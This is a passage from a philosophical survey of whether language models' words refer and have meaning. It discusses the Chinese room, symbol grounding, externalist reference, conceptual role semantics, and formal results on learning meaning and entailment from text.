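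That example is from 2023, and mistakes by that year's chatbots are weak evidence about current models. The argument from traceability depends less on the model's age, because even a model that always classified dolphins correctly might not provide a record of the facts it relied on. Such a record matters in medicine, for example. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc searched for chains of causes that could explain statistical links between mutations and diseases. One chain of about ten steps led from a mutation to early osteoporosis. It also predicted a slightly raised level of active vitamin D, which researchers could check in patients' records. The project's statistics came from a database of genomes, so it is only indirect evidence that combining Cyc with a language model would work.

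Few researchers outside Cyc's own company have adopted its approach. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls the reception lukewarm and suggests this may be partly because the system is closed to outsiders.

A combined system also has to translate between English and logic, and a translation error can ruin every later step. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate into Cyc's language a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a particular date in 2022. The result looked right at first glance, but GPT-3's version had the date touching the blue object, so Cyc could have reasoned from it without a logical error and still answered the wrong question.

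## Whether words can refer when a model has only text

WordNet's links and a language model's vectors can both record that owls are birds, but this does not show that the word "owl" in a model's answer refers to owls. It may only seem to because readers know what owls are. Three well-known arguments support this possibility, though the first is mainly about understanding.

### Searle's Chinese room

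In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a locked room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass him notes in Chinese, which he cannot read. The book tells him which characters to write in reply, going only by their shapes, and the replies are so good that the people outside think he speaks Chinese. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. In 1990 he put the argument roughly like this:

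1. Programs work on symbols only by their form (syntax).
2. Minds have thoughts that are about things (semantics).
3. "Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics."
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough to have a mind.

The story of the room is meant to support the third premise. The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the book and the notes, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that if he memorized the book and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But it is hard to know how far to trust our intuitions about this. GPT-3 uses its 175 billion weights for every token, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 5,500 years to produce a single token.

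The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared the third premise to an argument about light. Someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no glow, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce such waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see them. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, likewise treats the premise as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

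Another reply is to put the program in a robot, so that a camera connects its symbols to things. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols he couldn't read. That is a good answer about what he understands but a less convincing one about reference, because he might be writing the Chinese word for "hamburger" in response to actual hamburgers without knowing it.

### Harnad's dictionary

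In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything apart from what people read into them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Suppose you know no Chinese and try to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. You look up one string of characters and find another, which you can look up too, but you never get to anything except more characters. The argument is:

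1. A system that has only symbols can connect each symbol only with other symbols.
2. A symbol has a meaning of its own only if something connects it with what it stands for.
3. Therefore, the symbols in such a system have no meaning of their own.

Harnad thought the problem could be solved by tying some symbols to a system's ability to recognize things through its senses, and then building other meanings from those symbols. For example, someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

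Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that replacing symbols with vectors doesn't solve the problem. A model's vectors reflect how people use words, unlike the arbitrary symbols of older programs, but they are still related only to other vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think Harnad's solution is incomplete. Connecting the word "horse" to a stored image of a horse connects one representation to another, and we still need to explain why the image is about horses. A natural explanation is that horses caused it. If that causal connection is what makes the image about horses, it is no longer obvious that the connection has to go through a camera or an eye.

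### The octopus and the parrot

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020. In their story, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself.

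Small talk goes well. Then the islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how well it works. The octopus can't build one, because it doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, but it might get away with "Cool idea, great job!" Finally a bear chases her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has no useful answer. The general argument is:

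1. Meaning is a relation between the forms of language and something outside language, especially what speakers intend to communicate.
2. A model trained only on text receives only the forms.
3. Nobody can learn a relation by observing only one side of it.
4. Therefore, such a model cannot learn meaning.

The prediction about the bear has not held up well for models, since chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted this in 2023 and changed the story so that the islanders never notice the octopus. They write that its messages still seem to have no meaning of their own. The changed story no longer implies that the octopus will fail at anything, so the argument depends entirely on whether we share that intuition.

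The third premise is also doubtful, because the forms of language contain information about the other side of the relation. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of *veni, vidi, vici* ("I came, I saw, I conquered"), where the word order matches the order of events. Colour words that often occur together tend to name similar colours. A learner could use many such patterns to work out a good deal about how the world is organized.

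However, someone could know the organization without knowing which word stands for which thing, just as a map without place names may fit several islands equally well. Philosophers have made this objection since 1928, when the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that it is trivially easy to find a set of things that matches a given structure. A match in structure is therefore not enough to establish reference, although the premise is still too strong as it stands.

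In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Much of it was about practical harms, such as the energy that training uses and the prejudices in text from the internet. They also argued that when we read fluent text, we automatically imagine someone who meant something by it, so we find meaning even in text that a program put together from probabilities.

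People do imagine a speaker behind a model's text, but they also do so when a real speaker exists, so the habit doesn't show whether the text has meaning. A common reply to the parrot comparison is that models don't just repeat their training data. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models produce text that isn't in that data and have a limited capacity to memorize. This rules out literal parroting, but "stochastic" already allowed for new combinations, and these could still be meaningless if their parts are.

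### Inheriting reference from other speakers

All three arguments assume that a system needs its own connection to what its words stand for. In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people often refer to things without one. According to Kripke, someone names a person or thing, and the name then passes along a chain of speakers. When we say "Napoleon", we refer to the man at the start of that chain, even if we know almost nothing about him. Putnam made a similar point about kinds of things. He couldn't tell elms from beeches, but when he said "elm" he referred to elms, because other people could tell them apart.

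These views are called externalist because they hold that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), explain that we can't find out what "Paris" refers to by examining only the person who says "John is in Paris". If that is right, we can't settle whether a model's words refer by examining only its vectors.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model's words may refer to the same things as ours because the model was trained on words that people used to refer to those things. In one of their examples, a speaker called Lucy has only one belief about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it is false. Many people, for instance, know him only as the discoverer of the axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind had found earlier. Lucy still refers to Peano when she uses his name, because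 she learned it from people who used it for him.

Comparing a model with an ant shows why the history matters. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) adapts an example of Putnam's in which an ant crawling on a beach happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned". The ant's line has nothing to do with Nero, but when a model outputs the same sentence, the word "Nero" is there because people wrote about Nero.

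### Whether borrowing a name takes an intention

Kripke added a condition that a model may not meet. A person who learns a name has to intend to use it for the same thing as the people they learned it from. If you hear people call the emperor "Napoleon" and give the name to your pet aardvark, you are no longer using it to refer to the emperor. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism but doubts that reference is fixed without speakers' intentions.

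Intentions also determine which chain a word belongs to. A model learns from text about both Paris in France and Paris in Texas, so the word's history doesn't determine which city a particular answer is about. Rhee (2026) makes a related complaint in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, that externalists haven't explained how a model selects among the many things associated with an expression in a given context. Contextual vectors partly explain this selection, because the vector for "Paris" changes when "Texas" appears earlier in the text.

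Millière and Buckner describe several replies to the problem of intentions. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of intentions. Kripke wanted later uses of a name to continue earlier ones, and developers build models to continue the patterns in their training text. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement for intentions. She points to cases in which people refer to something involuntarily, and to young children's competence with language, and argues that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on a name.

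In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss a view they call bibliotechnism, that a model is a technology for passing on text, like a library or a printing press. A photocopy of a page about Napoleon is about Napoleon, although the photocopier intends nothing. Unlike a photocopier, a model also composes new sentences. To explain how these could refer, Lederman and Mahowald say that the model copies the individual words and arranges them in ways that depend on what made the original text intelligible.

 

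These replies work reasonably well for ordinary names, but they show only that the words refer. Nobody would say that the photocopier refers to Napoleon, or that it knows who he was. One can therefore accept Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion and still deny that a model understands the names it uses.

### Names a model coins itself

Inheritance can't explain how a name that nobody has used before refers to something. Suppose a chatbot draws a castle out of keyboard characters and calls the left tower "Brindle". It then says that Brindle is taller than the gatehouse and uses the name consistently for the rest of the conversation. No chain of speakers connects "Brindle" to that tower. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem.

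Lederman and Mahowald develop one answer, which is to credit the model with intentions after all. On the theory they use, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them is the most tractable way to explain its behaviour. If the best explanation of the conversation is that the chatbot meant the left tower by "Brindle", then it did. The answer therefore depends on how well other explanations account for the behaviour, and they regard success with new names as only some evidence that models have representational states.

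According to Millière and Buckner, Pepp suggests something more modest, a basic ability to have a particular object in mind, which a model might have through processing what it reads and generates. Grindrod considers a third possibility, based on the work of the philosopher Gareth Evans, that models can use existing names meaningfully but can't take part in establishing what a name refers to.

A defender of bibliotechnism could also reply that "Brindle" is short for "the left tower of this drawing", and that those words already have meanings. This reply seems right when the chatbot introduces the name with a description. It is less persuasive when the chatbot starts using a name without explanation and we learn from its later remarks which part of the drawing the name stands for.

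### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask about a model's internal states as well as its words. Their question is whether a vector can be about something outside language, whatever people read into the output. They call this the vector grounding problem, and they begin by separating five things that researchers mean by grounding. For the word "dog", these are:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" with |
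|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | the system's own images of dogs, or other traces of sensing and acting |
| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | the concept that the other person in a conversation has in mind |
| Epistemic | stored information about dogs, as in a database |

Only referential grounding connects a representation directly with the world. The other four kinds connect it with other representations, which need grounding themselves. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

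Coelho Mollo and Millière use a family of theories that philosophers developed for animals to say when a state is referentially grounded. The first main condition in these theories is that the state carries information about something because of a causal connection. Smoke carries information about fire in this sense, but it doesn't represent fire and can't misrepresent it. The second is that evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carried that information. This selection gives the state the function of carrying the information, which makes misrepresentation possible.

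Millière and Buckner illustrate this with a frog. Suppose flies usually trigger a certain state in its brain, but bees sometimes do too. If the state represented whatever triggers it, it would represent "flies or bees" and could never be wrong. If evolution selected the state for detecting flies, it represents flies, and it is wrong when a bee triggers it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text can satisfy the first condition. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but what they say about it is connected to uranium through other people's words. A model's words are connected to uranium in the same way. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model differs substantially from people because it depends on such connections for everything.

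The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose a character in a story in the training text wrongly says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. During pretraining, "Sydney" is the right prediction at that point, because predictions are judged by whether they match the text, not by whether they are true of Australia.

Post-training can change this, because people rank the model's answers partly on truthfulness. The developers then train a second model to predict these rankings, and use its scores as rewards in further training of the first. If the raters prefer "Canberra" because it is Australia's capital, training is more likely to preserve internal states that help the model get Australian geography right. Those states then have the function of tracking a fact about Australia, and if the model later answers "Sydney", it has misrepresented that fact. The states can have this function without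 being reliable, just as a prey animal's alarm can represent predators even if most of its alarms are false.

Raters reward what they believe. If they all thought Australia's capital was Sydney, training would favour "Sydney". One could therefore object that the model's states track what raters approve of, much as one could say that the frog's state tracks flies or bees. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that raters were instructed to reward truth, so approving a falsehood is a failure of the process. This answer is stronger when a computer can check the result, for example by running a program the model has written, because success then doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

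*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version of the argument, keeps the two conditions and maintains that language models can meet both. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that pretraining alone may sometimes be enough. Their example is a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game, since tracking the board helps it predict the next move.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding is good for if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that it allows a model to be wrong. Without it, a reader could take "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as false, but the model itself would not have made an error.

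### Solving the problem or going around it

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models avoid the grounding problem rather than solve it, by using content that people have already grounded. On their account, a person with a question can reach claims about the world by interpreting either what others have written or a model's output, and in both cases the interpretation gives the words their meaning. People also connect with the world through experience, such as looking out of the window to see what colour the snow is, and models have no equivalent.

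For a person in situation h, let P_human(h) be the set of claims that an ideally careful reader could draw from reliable sources, and let P_AI(h) be the set of claims that the person takes from the model's output. The model's route is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that every claim in the first set is also in the second. Suppose someone asks about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, and the sources support the claims that it opened in 1932 and that it carries trains. If the output says only that it opened in 1932, it is sound, though incomplete. If it adds an unsupported claim about the builders' favourite lunch, that is a hallucination, even if the claim happens to be true. On the other hand, a false claim isn't a hallucination if the sources contain the same error.

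This framework usefully describes what can go wrong and explains how models can be informative without any experience. It gives less support to the claim that their output has no meaning of its own, because Floridi and colleagues define the last step of the model's route as the user's interpretation and so place the meaning with the user from the start. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that people grounded the content first and that the model has no direct access to the world. They disagree with Floridi and colleagues about whether a state can inherit content and still have it in its own right, as people's thoughts about uranium seem to.

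If Grindrod is right, we may not need to settle this to know whether a model's output is meaningful. Grindrod argues that the output can be meaningful even if the model has no mental states, because the output draws on a language that existed before any particular speaker.

### What images and tools change

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that image input is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to refer. They imagine researchers giving millions of people an implant that records everything they see, hear and do from birth, then training a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would have far richer information than any language model and would closely link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feeling of a kick, but it would still be predicting records of other people's contact with the world.

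How much images matter therefore depends on what one thought was missing. For Harnad, they matter a great deal, because recognizing things gives the first words their meaning. Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems that learn from form alone, so it doesn't rule out learning meaning from text paired with pictures. Images would not change Searle's mind, since he had already dismissed the robot's camera as a source of more symbols. For Mandelkern and Linzen, the name "Peano" refers to Peano whether or not the model has seen a photograph of him. Someone who thinks understanding requires felt experience will want to know whether the system feels anything, and giving it images doesn't answer that question.

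Acting on the world matters more in Coelho Mollo and Millière's account. They don't think a language model gains a new ability to refer just because engineers attach it to a robot and use it to translate commands. But developers now train some systems, including Google's Gemini Robotics, on images, language and movements together. At least some internal states then persist because they help the robot do things like pick up the right cup. Whether the robot succeeds depends on which cup it picks up, not on how a person rates a sentence.

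Tools can also give a model new causal connections to the world. A chatbot that reads a thermometer through a weather service can give an answer that depends on today's temperature, which no training text could supply. But on this account, the model's states get the function of tracking the temperature only if training selected them for it. It is also unclear what has the content when a system combines a model with memory, search and other software. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different parts may get their content in different ways. Floridi and colleagues argue that tools and checks make sound answers more common but are no reason to attribute understanding to the model.

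### Which disagreements are about models

Søgaard sorts the debate into five positions, according to whether models learn how words relate to one another, whether their words also refer, and what makes them refer:

| Position | Relations among words | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Only syntax | no | no |
| Relations only | yes | no |
| Reference through structure | yes | yes, because the model's internal organization matches the world's |
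| Reference through chains | yes | yes, because people used the words to refer |
| Reference for chatbots only | yes | only after training on human feedback |

Searle holds the first position, as do Bender and Koller. Mandelkern and Linzen hold the fourth. Søgaard puts Coelho Mollo and Millière in the last. That placement fits their 2023 argument better than their later suggestion that pretraining may sometimes be enough.

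Søgaard argues that language models must have learned some relations among words, because they are too small to memorize their training text yet can draw sensible inferences from new text. Someone could still call this syntax, but Søgaard suspects that such people mostly agree with those who call it knowledge of how words relate.

Whether structure gives words reference depends partly on how models work and partly on what reference requires. Researchers have found that vectors for different languages are arranged so similarly that a program can produce a bilingual dictionary by matching them, without seeing any translations. Vectors from text can also be matched to vectors from images. Søgaard takes this as evidence of reference in a weak sense, meaning a match with some other representation of the world. But matching "dog" with "Hund" connects two words, and Harnad's learner already had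 many such connections. More experiments of this kind could reveal a closer match, but they could not show that a match is enough for reference.

The choice between structure and chains is mostly about meaning. Søgaard imagines two models that learn from the same text and both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". The first relies on "slams" and the second on "Benny". Their words have the same history, so an externalist has no reason to say that the first model understands better, although it seems to. This is a good objection to explaining understanding by history alone. It is weaker against Mandelkern and Linzen, whose claim is about reference, since a well-informed person and a confused one can both refer to Peano.

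No test on a model could settle whether only chatbots refer. Suppose a developer post-trains a model that already does so well that none of its weights change. The original and the chatbot are identical, but only the chatbot has the history that reference is supposed to require. Søgaard considers it absurd that one could understand language and the other not. A defender of the view could compare them to a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery, which differ only in where they came from. The comparison shows that the view is consistent, but it also means that the difference in content would explain nothing about how the two models behave.

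Søgaard himself proposes that structure and chains both contribute, to different degrees for different words. The relations among colours might largely fix what "orange" refers to, while "Peano" depends on a chain of speakers. Words like "and" and "but" don't seem to refer to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model may learn the whole meaning of such words by learning how they relate to the rest of the language.

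## Whether a word's meaning is its role among other words

We know what "and" means because we know how to reason with it. From "Ann sang and Bob danced" we can infer "Ann sang", and from the two halves we can infer the whole. According to conceptual role semantics, most words are more like "and" than they seem, because a concept's content depends on its role in thinking. The philosopher Ned Block defended a version of this view in 1986. It comes closer than any other theory of meaning to justifying the idea that a model can learn what words mean from the words that appear around them.

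### Meaningful words without clear referents

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply the view to language models. Besides "perpetual motion machine", their examples of meaningful terms without a clear referent include "justice", which nobody can point to, and "king of San Francisco". San Francisco has no king, but we can discuss where in the city he would live.

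They argue that reference doesn't explain much even for an ordinary term like "postage stamp". We can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house for very large packages, or stamps that intelligent ants make from pheromones. We never considered these cases when we learned the term, but we recognize them as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered. When credit cards were introduced, people knew at once that they could use them to buy stamps.

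These examples show that an expression can have meaning without a referent, but not that a whole vocabulary could. "Perpetual motion machine" is made up of words, such as "machine", that do refer to things. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, more important for some words than for others. "Water" had a meaning before anyone knew about H₂O, and the discovery enriched that meaning. They think images or other sensory input could enrich a model's meanings in the same way.

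They also explain why text might be enough to learn roles. Gravity causes the moon's movements, so astronomers can infer a theory of gravity from those movements. Likewise, people's concepts shape what they write, so a learner may be able to infer the relations among those concepts from the writing.

### Why a role is more than a similarity

"Buy" and "sell" have similar vectors because people use both words near "price", "house" and "shares". Someone who knows the words' roles can infer from "Ann sold Bob a car" that Bob bought the car from Ann, and knows not to infer that Ann bought it from Bob. "Buy" and "purchase" also have similar vectors, but replacing one with the other doesn't require swapping the names. The cosine similarity of two words' vectors doesn't show whether the names must be swapped. Nor does it show that buying a car is one way of acquiring it, along with others such as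 inheriting it.

A word's role includes all these patterns of inference, and a network can compute such inferences from vectors and word order. The role account therefore supports the middle form of the similarity account, that vectors can hold what speakers know about words. It contradicts the strong form, because two words could be equally close to "sell" and have different roles.

Some of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence, such as models whose vectors match people's similarity ratings, supports only the weaker claim about similarity. Their examples of models answering factual questions and solving quantitative problems are better evidence of roles, because these tasks require using several concepts together.

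### Association, perception and action

A critic can object that a language model has learned which words go together, not what follows from what. "Salt" makes "pepper" more likely to come next, for example, but nobody infers pepper from salt. Piantadosi and Hill write that a model has acquired part of the role of "postage stamp" once it assigns a high probability to stamps being affixed to letters. That conclusion seems premature, because a model can also assign a high probability to "pepper" after "salt".

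Unfamiliar names make a better test because no past association between them could explain a correct answer. Anyone who knows "sell" can infer from "Zorb sold Quill a flane" that Quill bought a flane from Zorb. But the sentence pattern is still familiar. Millière and Buckner describe a careful form of scepticism, which holds that models succeed on cases similar enough to their training examples and fail on really new ones. Sceptics cite tasks on which a superficial change of wording makes performance collapse. Such failures count against a model, but we shouldn't demand perfectly formal reasoning, since an argument's content also affects how well people reason.

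The objection also depends on what inference is. The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that it involves commitments. If you say that Ann sold Bob a car, others can hold you to the claim that Bob bought one. A model might produce the right sentence without being committed to anything. Block's version concerns the causes and effects of mental states, so a mechanism learned from statistics could count as inference if it reliably led from the right premises to the right conclusions.

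Block's roles pose a different problem for text-only models because they run from perception through reasoning to action, as when a driver sees a red light, thinks that it is red and brakes. A text-only model has at most the reasoning part. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* makes a similar point, that even a theory based on inference needs links from experience into language and from language to action. Block also thought that meaning had a second component, a word's relation to the world, so his theory doesn't imply that a text-only model could have everything a person means by a word.

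Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they claim only that models have part of the role. How much is missing depends on the word. Van Duijn and colleagues mention "prime number" and "quark" as further concepts that people don't ground directly in perception, and for these, relations to other words may be most of the role. Much more is missing for "red" or "tickle".

### Whether one change would change every meaning

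Holism is the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed the objection that learning one new word could then change the meanings of all the others. Someone who learns "escrow" connects it to "buy" and "sell", which are connected to "money" and other words. No two people know exactly the same words, so they would never mean quite the same thing by any word, and it would be hard to explain how they communicate.

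Word vectors let us measure how much a word's meaning changes. In *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) distinguish a change in a word's coordinates (absolute instability) from a change in its distances to other words (differential instability). Rotating all the vectors together changes their coordinates but not the cosines between them. They argue that only differential instability could threaten communication.

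To measure this, they counted which words occur together in *The Making of Americans*, a very long and repetitive novel by Gertrude Stein. They then added a short story by Ernest Hemingway, which made the text only 0.3% longer, and counted again. The cosines between "know" and its nearest neighbours all changed slightly. The cosine between "know" and "understand", for example, went from 0.9523 to 0.9528. The nine nearest neighbours of "know" stayed in the same order. "Glass" changed much more, because Stein uses it only twice, while Hemingway uses it five times in a story set in a café. Its nearest neighbours changed from "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" to "saucer", "waiter" and "table".

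The researchers repeated the test with word2vec, training it first on 143 million words from Wikipedia and then again with 21 million words added from an encyclopedia of philosophy. "Can" kept the same ten neighbours, and only the last two changed places. "Atomism", which occurred nine times in the Wikipedia text and 662 times in the added text, kept seven of its ten. Since word2vec starts from random numbers, retraining alone may explain some of that change.

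Grindrod and colleagues conclude that this instability is harmless and even useful, because it shows where usage has changed. They also suggest that successful communication may be a matter of degree. In their example, a cook asks a guest whether he likes peas, and he says yes. The two understand "peas" slightly differently, but this doesn't matter until the cook serves marrowfat peas, which the guest dislikes.

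This answer is convincing for vectors, but it only partly answers the objection to conceptual roles, because it measures stability by nearest neighbours. "Whale" could keep nearly all its neighbours even if people stopped inferring that whales are fish. To defend conceptual roles in the same way, we would need to measure how much people's inferences change.

### When text is not enough

Piantadosi and Hill argue that we can tell which meanings a model has only from how its internal states relate to each other, not from its training data. But we can sometimes prove mathematically what no learner could get from a given kind of data. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied a learner that can check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context.

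The idea comes from programmers' habit of writing checks such as "assert x == 3". These checks usually hold, so code contains clues about what its expressions mean. The imaginary learner has more help than real text gives, because it can choose its questions and always gets a true answer. After a finite number of questions, it must assign each expression a representation. A second program, which can't ask questions, must then tell from two expressions' representations whether the expressions have the same value in any given context.

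The learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as "2+6" always equals 8. The method is simple:

1. List all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first.
2. Ask whether each string in turn has the same value as the expression.
3. Stop at the first match and use its place in the list as the representation.

The searches for "2+6" and "5+3" both stop at "8", so the two expressions get the same representation. Every search ends, since every expression equals itself. The learner can tell which expressions are equal without knowing that "8" stands for eight of anything.

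When values depend on context, the learner can fail. Suppose a language contains a secret number M, and the expression "small" is true after a number n if n is less than M. The learner checks whether "small" has the same value as "true" after various numbers up to 1,000, and the answer is always yes. It would get the same answers whether M was infinite or 1,001, so it produces the same representations in both cases. But after 5,000, "small" is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001, so the representations must be wrong in one case. However many checks the learner makes before stopping, its representations will be wrong for some value of M.

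Merrill and colleagues conclude that language models without grounding seem fundamentally limited. But a person who could only ask these questions wouldn't find M either, so the proof concerns the limits of finite evidence as much as the limits of machines. It also requires perfect answers for numbers of any size. If the learner knew that M was at most a million, it could find M with about 20 questions by halving the range each time. The researchers expect natural languages to be harder, but they don't prove anything about them.

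Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested the idea on trained models in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022). Models that learned only from expressions in a simple logical language could consistently evaluate and compare those expressions when each had a fixed value. The models did substantially worse when the values were no longer fixed but everything else stayed the same.

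### When text reveals what follows from what

A year later, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) reached a more positive result on two of the same questions (what text contains and what an ideal learner could extract from it). They studied entailment in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true.

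They start with speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose John is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two cats, and the only sentences are "John has no cats", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats". If he has two, the last two sentences are both true, and speakers choose each half the time. The probabilities of the first two sentences in a text are then:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
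|---|---|---|
| John has two cats | John has two cats | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| John has two cats | John has a cat | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| John has a cat | John has a cat | 1/3 × 1 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12 |
| John has a cat | John has two cats | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |

After "John has two cats", speakers are as likely to say "John has a cat" as to repeat themselves, because the first sentence entails the second. After "John has a cat", they are much less likely to say "John has two cats" than to repeat themselves, because he may have only one. Someone who knew only these probabilities could work out which sentence entails the other.

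Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random, so the main theorem is about speakers who try to be informative and brief. Saying "I have a cat" after "I have two cats" would waste the listener's time. If $ marks the end of a text, the test for whether x entails y is

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

The left side compares saying y after x with stopping after x. The right side makes the same comparison when the speaker has already said y, so repeating it adds nothing. If the two sides are equal, y also adds nothing after x, which suggests that x already contained y. The researchers later published a correction because a sentence that almost contradicts x can also pass the test.

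This seems to conflict with the 2021 result, but the two rest on different assumptions:

| | 2021: recovery can fail | 2022: entailment can be recovered |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner has | finitely many true answers | the exact probability of every text |
| Meaning | can change with context | fixed for each sentence |
| Speakers | no assumptions about their goals | informative, brief and never redundant |
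| What it must recover | sameness of value in every context | entailment between sentences |

Both results are about relations between expressions, not what the expressions refer to. A learner could discover that having two cats entails having a cat without knowing what cats are. This limitation matters less for conceptual roles, because entailments are a large part of them. The 2022 theorem is the most exact support for the claim that text can contain conceptual roles.

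An ideal model is a demanding assumption, though. Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting sentences directly would require about 10 billion sentences, roughly the amount in GPT-3's training data. For ten-word sentences, the estimate was about ten million times higher.

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probabilities from models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2 to test whether one ordinary English sentence follows from another. The test beat chance on several large collections of sentences, and it usually worked better with models that predicted text better. However, sentences that followed from earlier ones were more likely than the theory predicted, not less, so the test had to be read in reverse.

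The likely reason is that people are redundant: they repeat themselves for emphasis, sum up and draw conclusions. One reviewer, for example, complains of finding a lemon in a beer, then adds that it was not an orange but a lemon. In samples from six kinds of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them, far more than if writers always avoided redundancy. The models' probabilities contain information about entailment, but the researchers needed examples with known answers to discover which way to read it.

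### Words that change with their surroundings

The 2022 theorem assumes that each sentence has a fixed meaning, which many philosophers doubt. If someone paints brown leaves green, "The leaves are green" may be true for a photographer and false for a botanist. Contextualists think nearly every sentence depends on context in this way. Semantic minimalists reply that each sentence also has a literal meaning, which its words and grammar determine.

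Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, argues that transformers combine minimalism and contextualism. Each token has a standing meaning, its fixed vector, as in minimalism. This meaning contributes to every use, but attention changes the vector on practically every occasion, as in contextualism. However, the architecture has no obvious place for a fixed sentence meaning. The vectors for "Birds fly", for example, are different if the sentence before it is about London.

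This also affects how a model handles words with several senses. The senses of "book" (a physical object and a story) are related, while those of "rock" (stone and music) are not. Many theorists treat the two cases differently, but a transformer starts with one vector for the word in both. In BERT, the fixed vector for "rock" has "stone", "pop", "punk" and "boulder" among its nearest neighbours. Grindrod cites a study in which the distances between senses in BERT's contextual vectors correlated with people's judgements of how closely the senses were related.

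A theory of conceptual roles needs something like this, because inferences depend on the sense of a word. We can infer that a rock is hard only if "rock" means stone. But Grindrod assumes from the start that language models interpret text, or at least usefully model a system that does. So the argument describes how meaning could work in a transformer and is not evidence that transformers understand.

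### Why text carries so much experience

If people learn much of what they know about cats by seeing and touching them, it is puzzling that a program can learn so much from text. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics*, call this the distributional paradox. They explain it by proposing that such programs capture the patterns of use that a community shares, rather than the concepts in any one person's head.

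People with bodies and senses created those patterns. They talk about what they see, do and care about, and over generations they keep the ways of speaking that are easy to learn and useful for communication. Language therefore becomes partly grounded by proxy, and a program can pick up traces of experiences it has never had. One study that Contreras Kallens and Christiansen describe grouped words by how adults used them when talking to children, and it put "playdough" among the foods, presumably because small children often eat it.

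The explanation also suggests that text should be less informative about more private experiences. The feeling of performing an action is more private than the look of an object, so conversation may contain less information about it. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen suggest that this is why earlier models had more trouble with verbs. It would also be consistent with the models' poor ratings of bodily experience.

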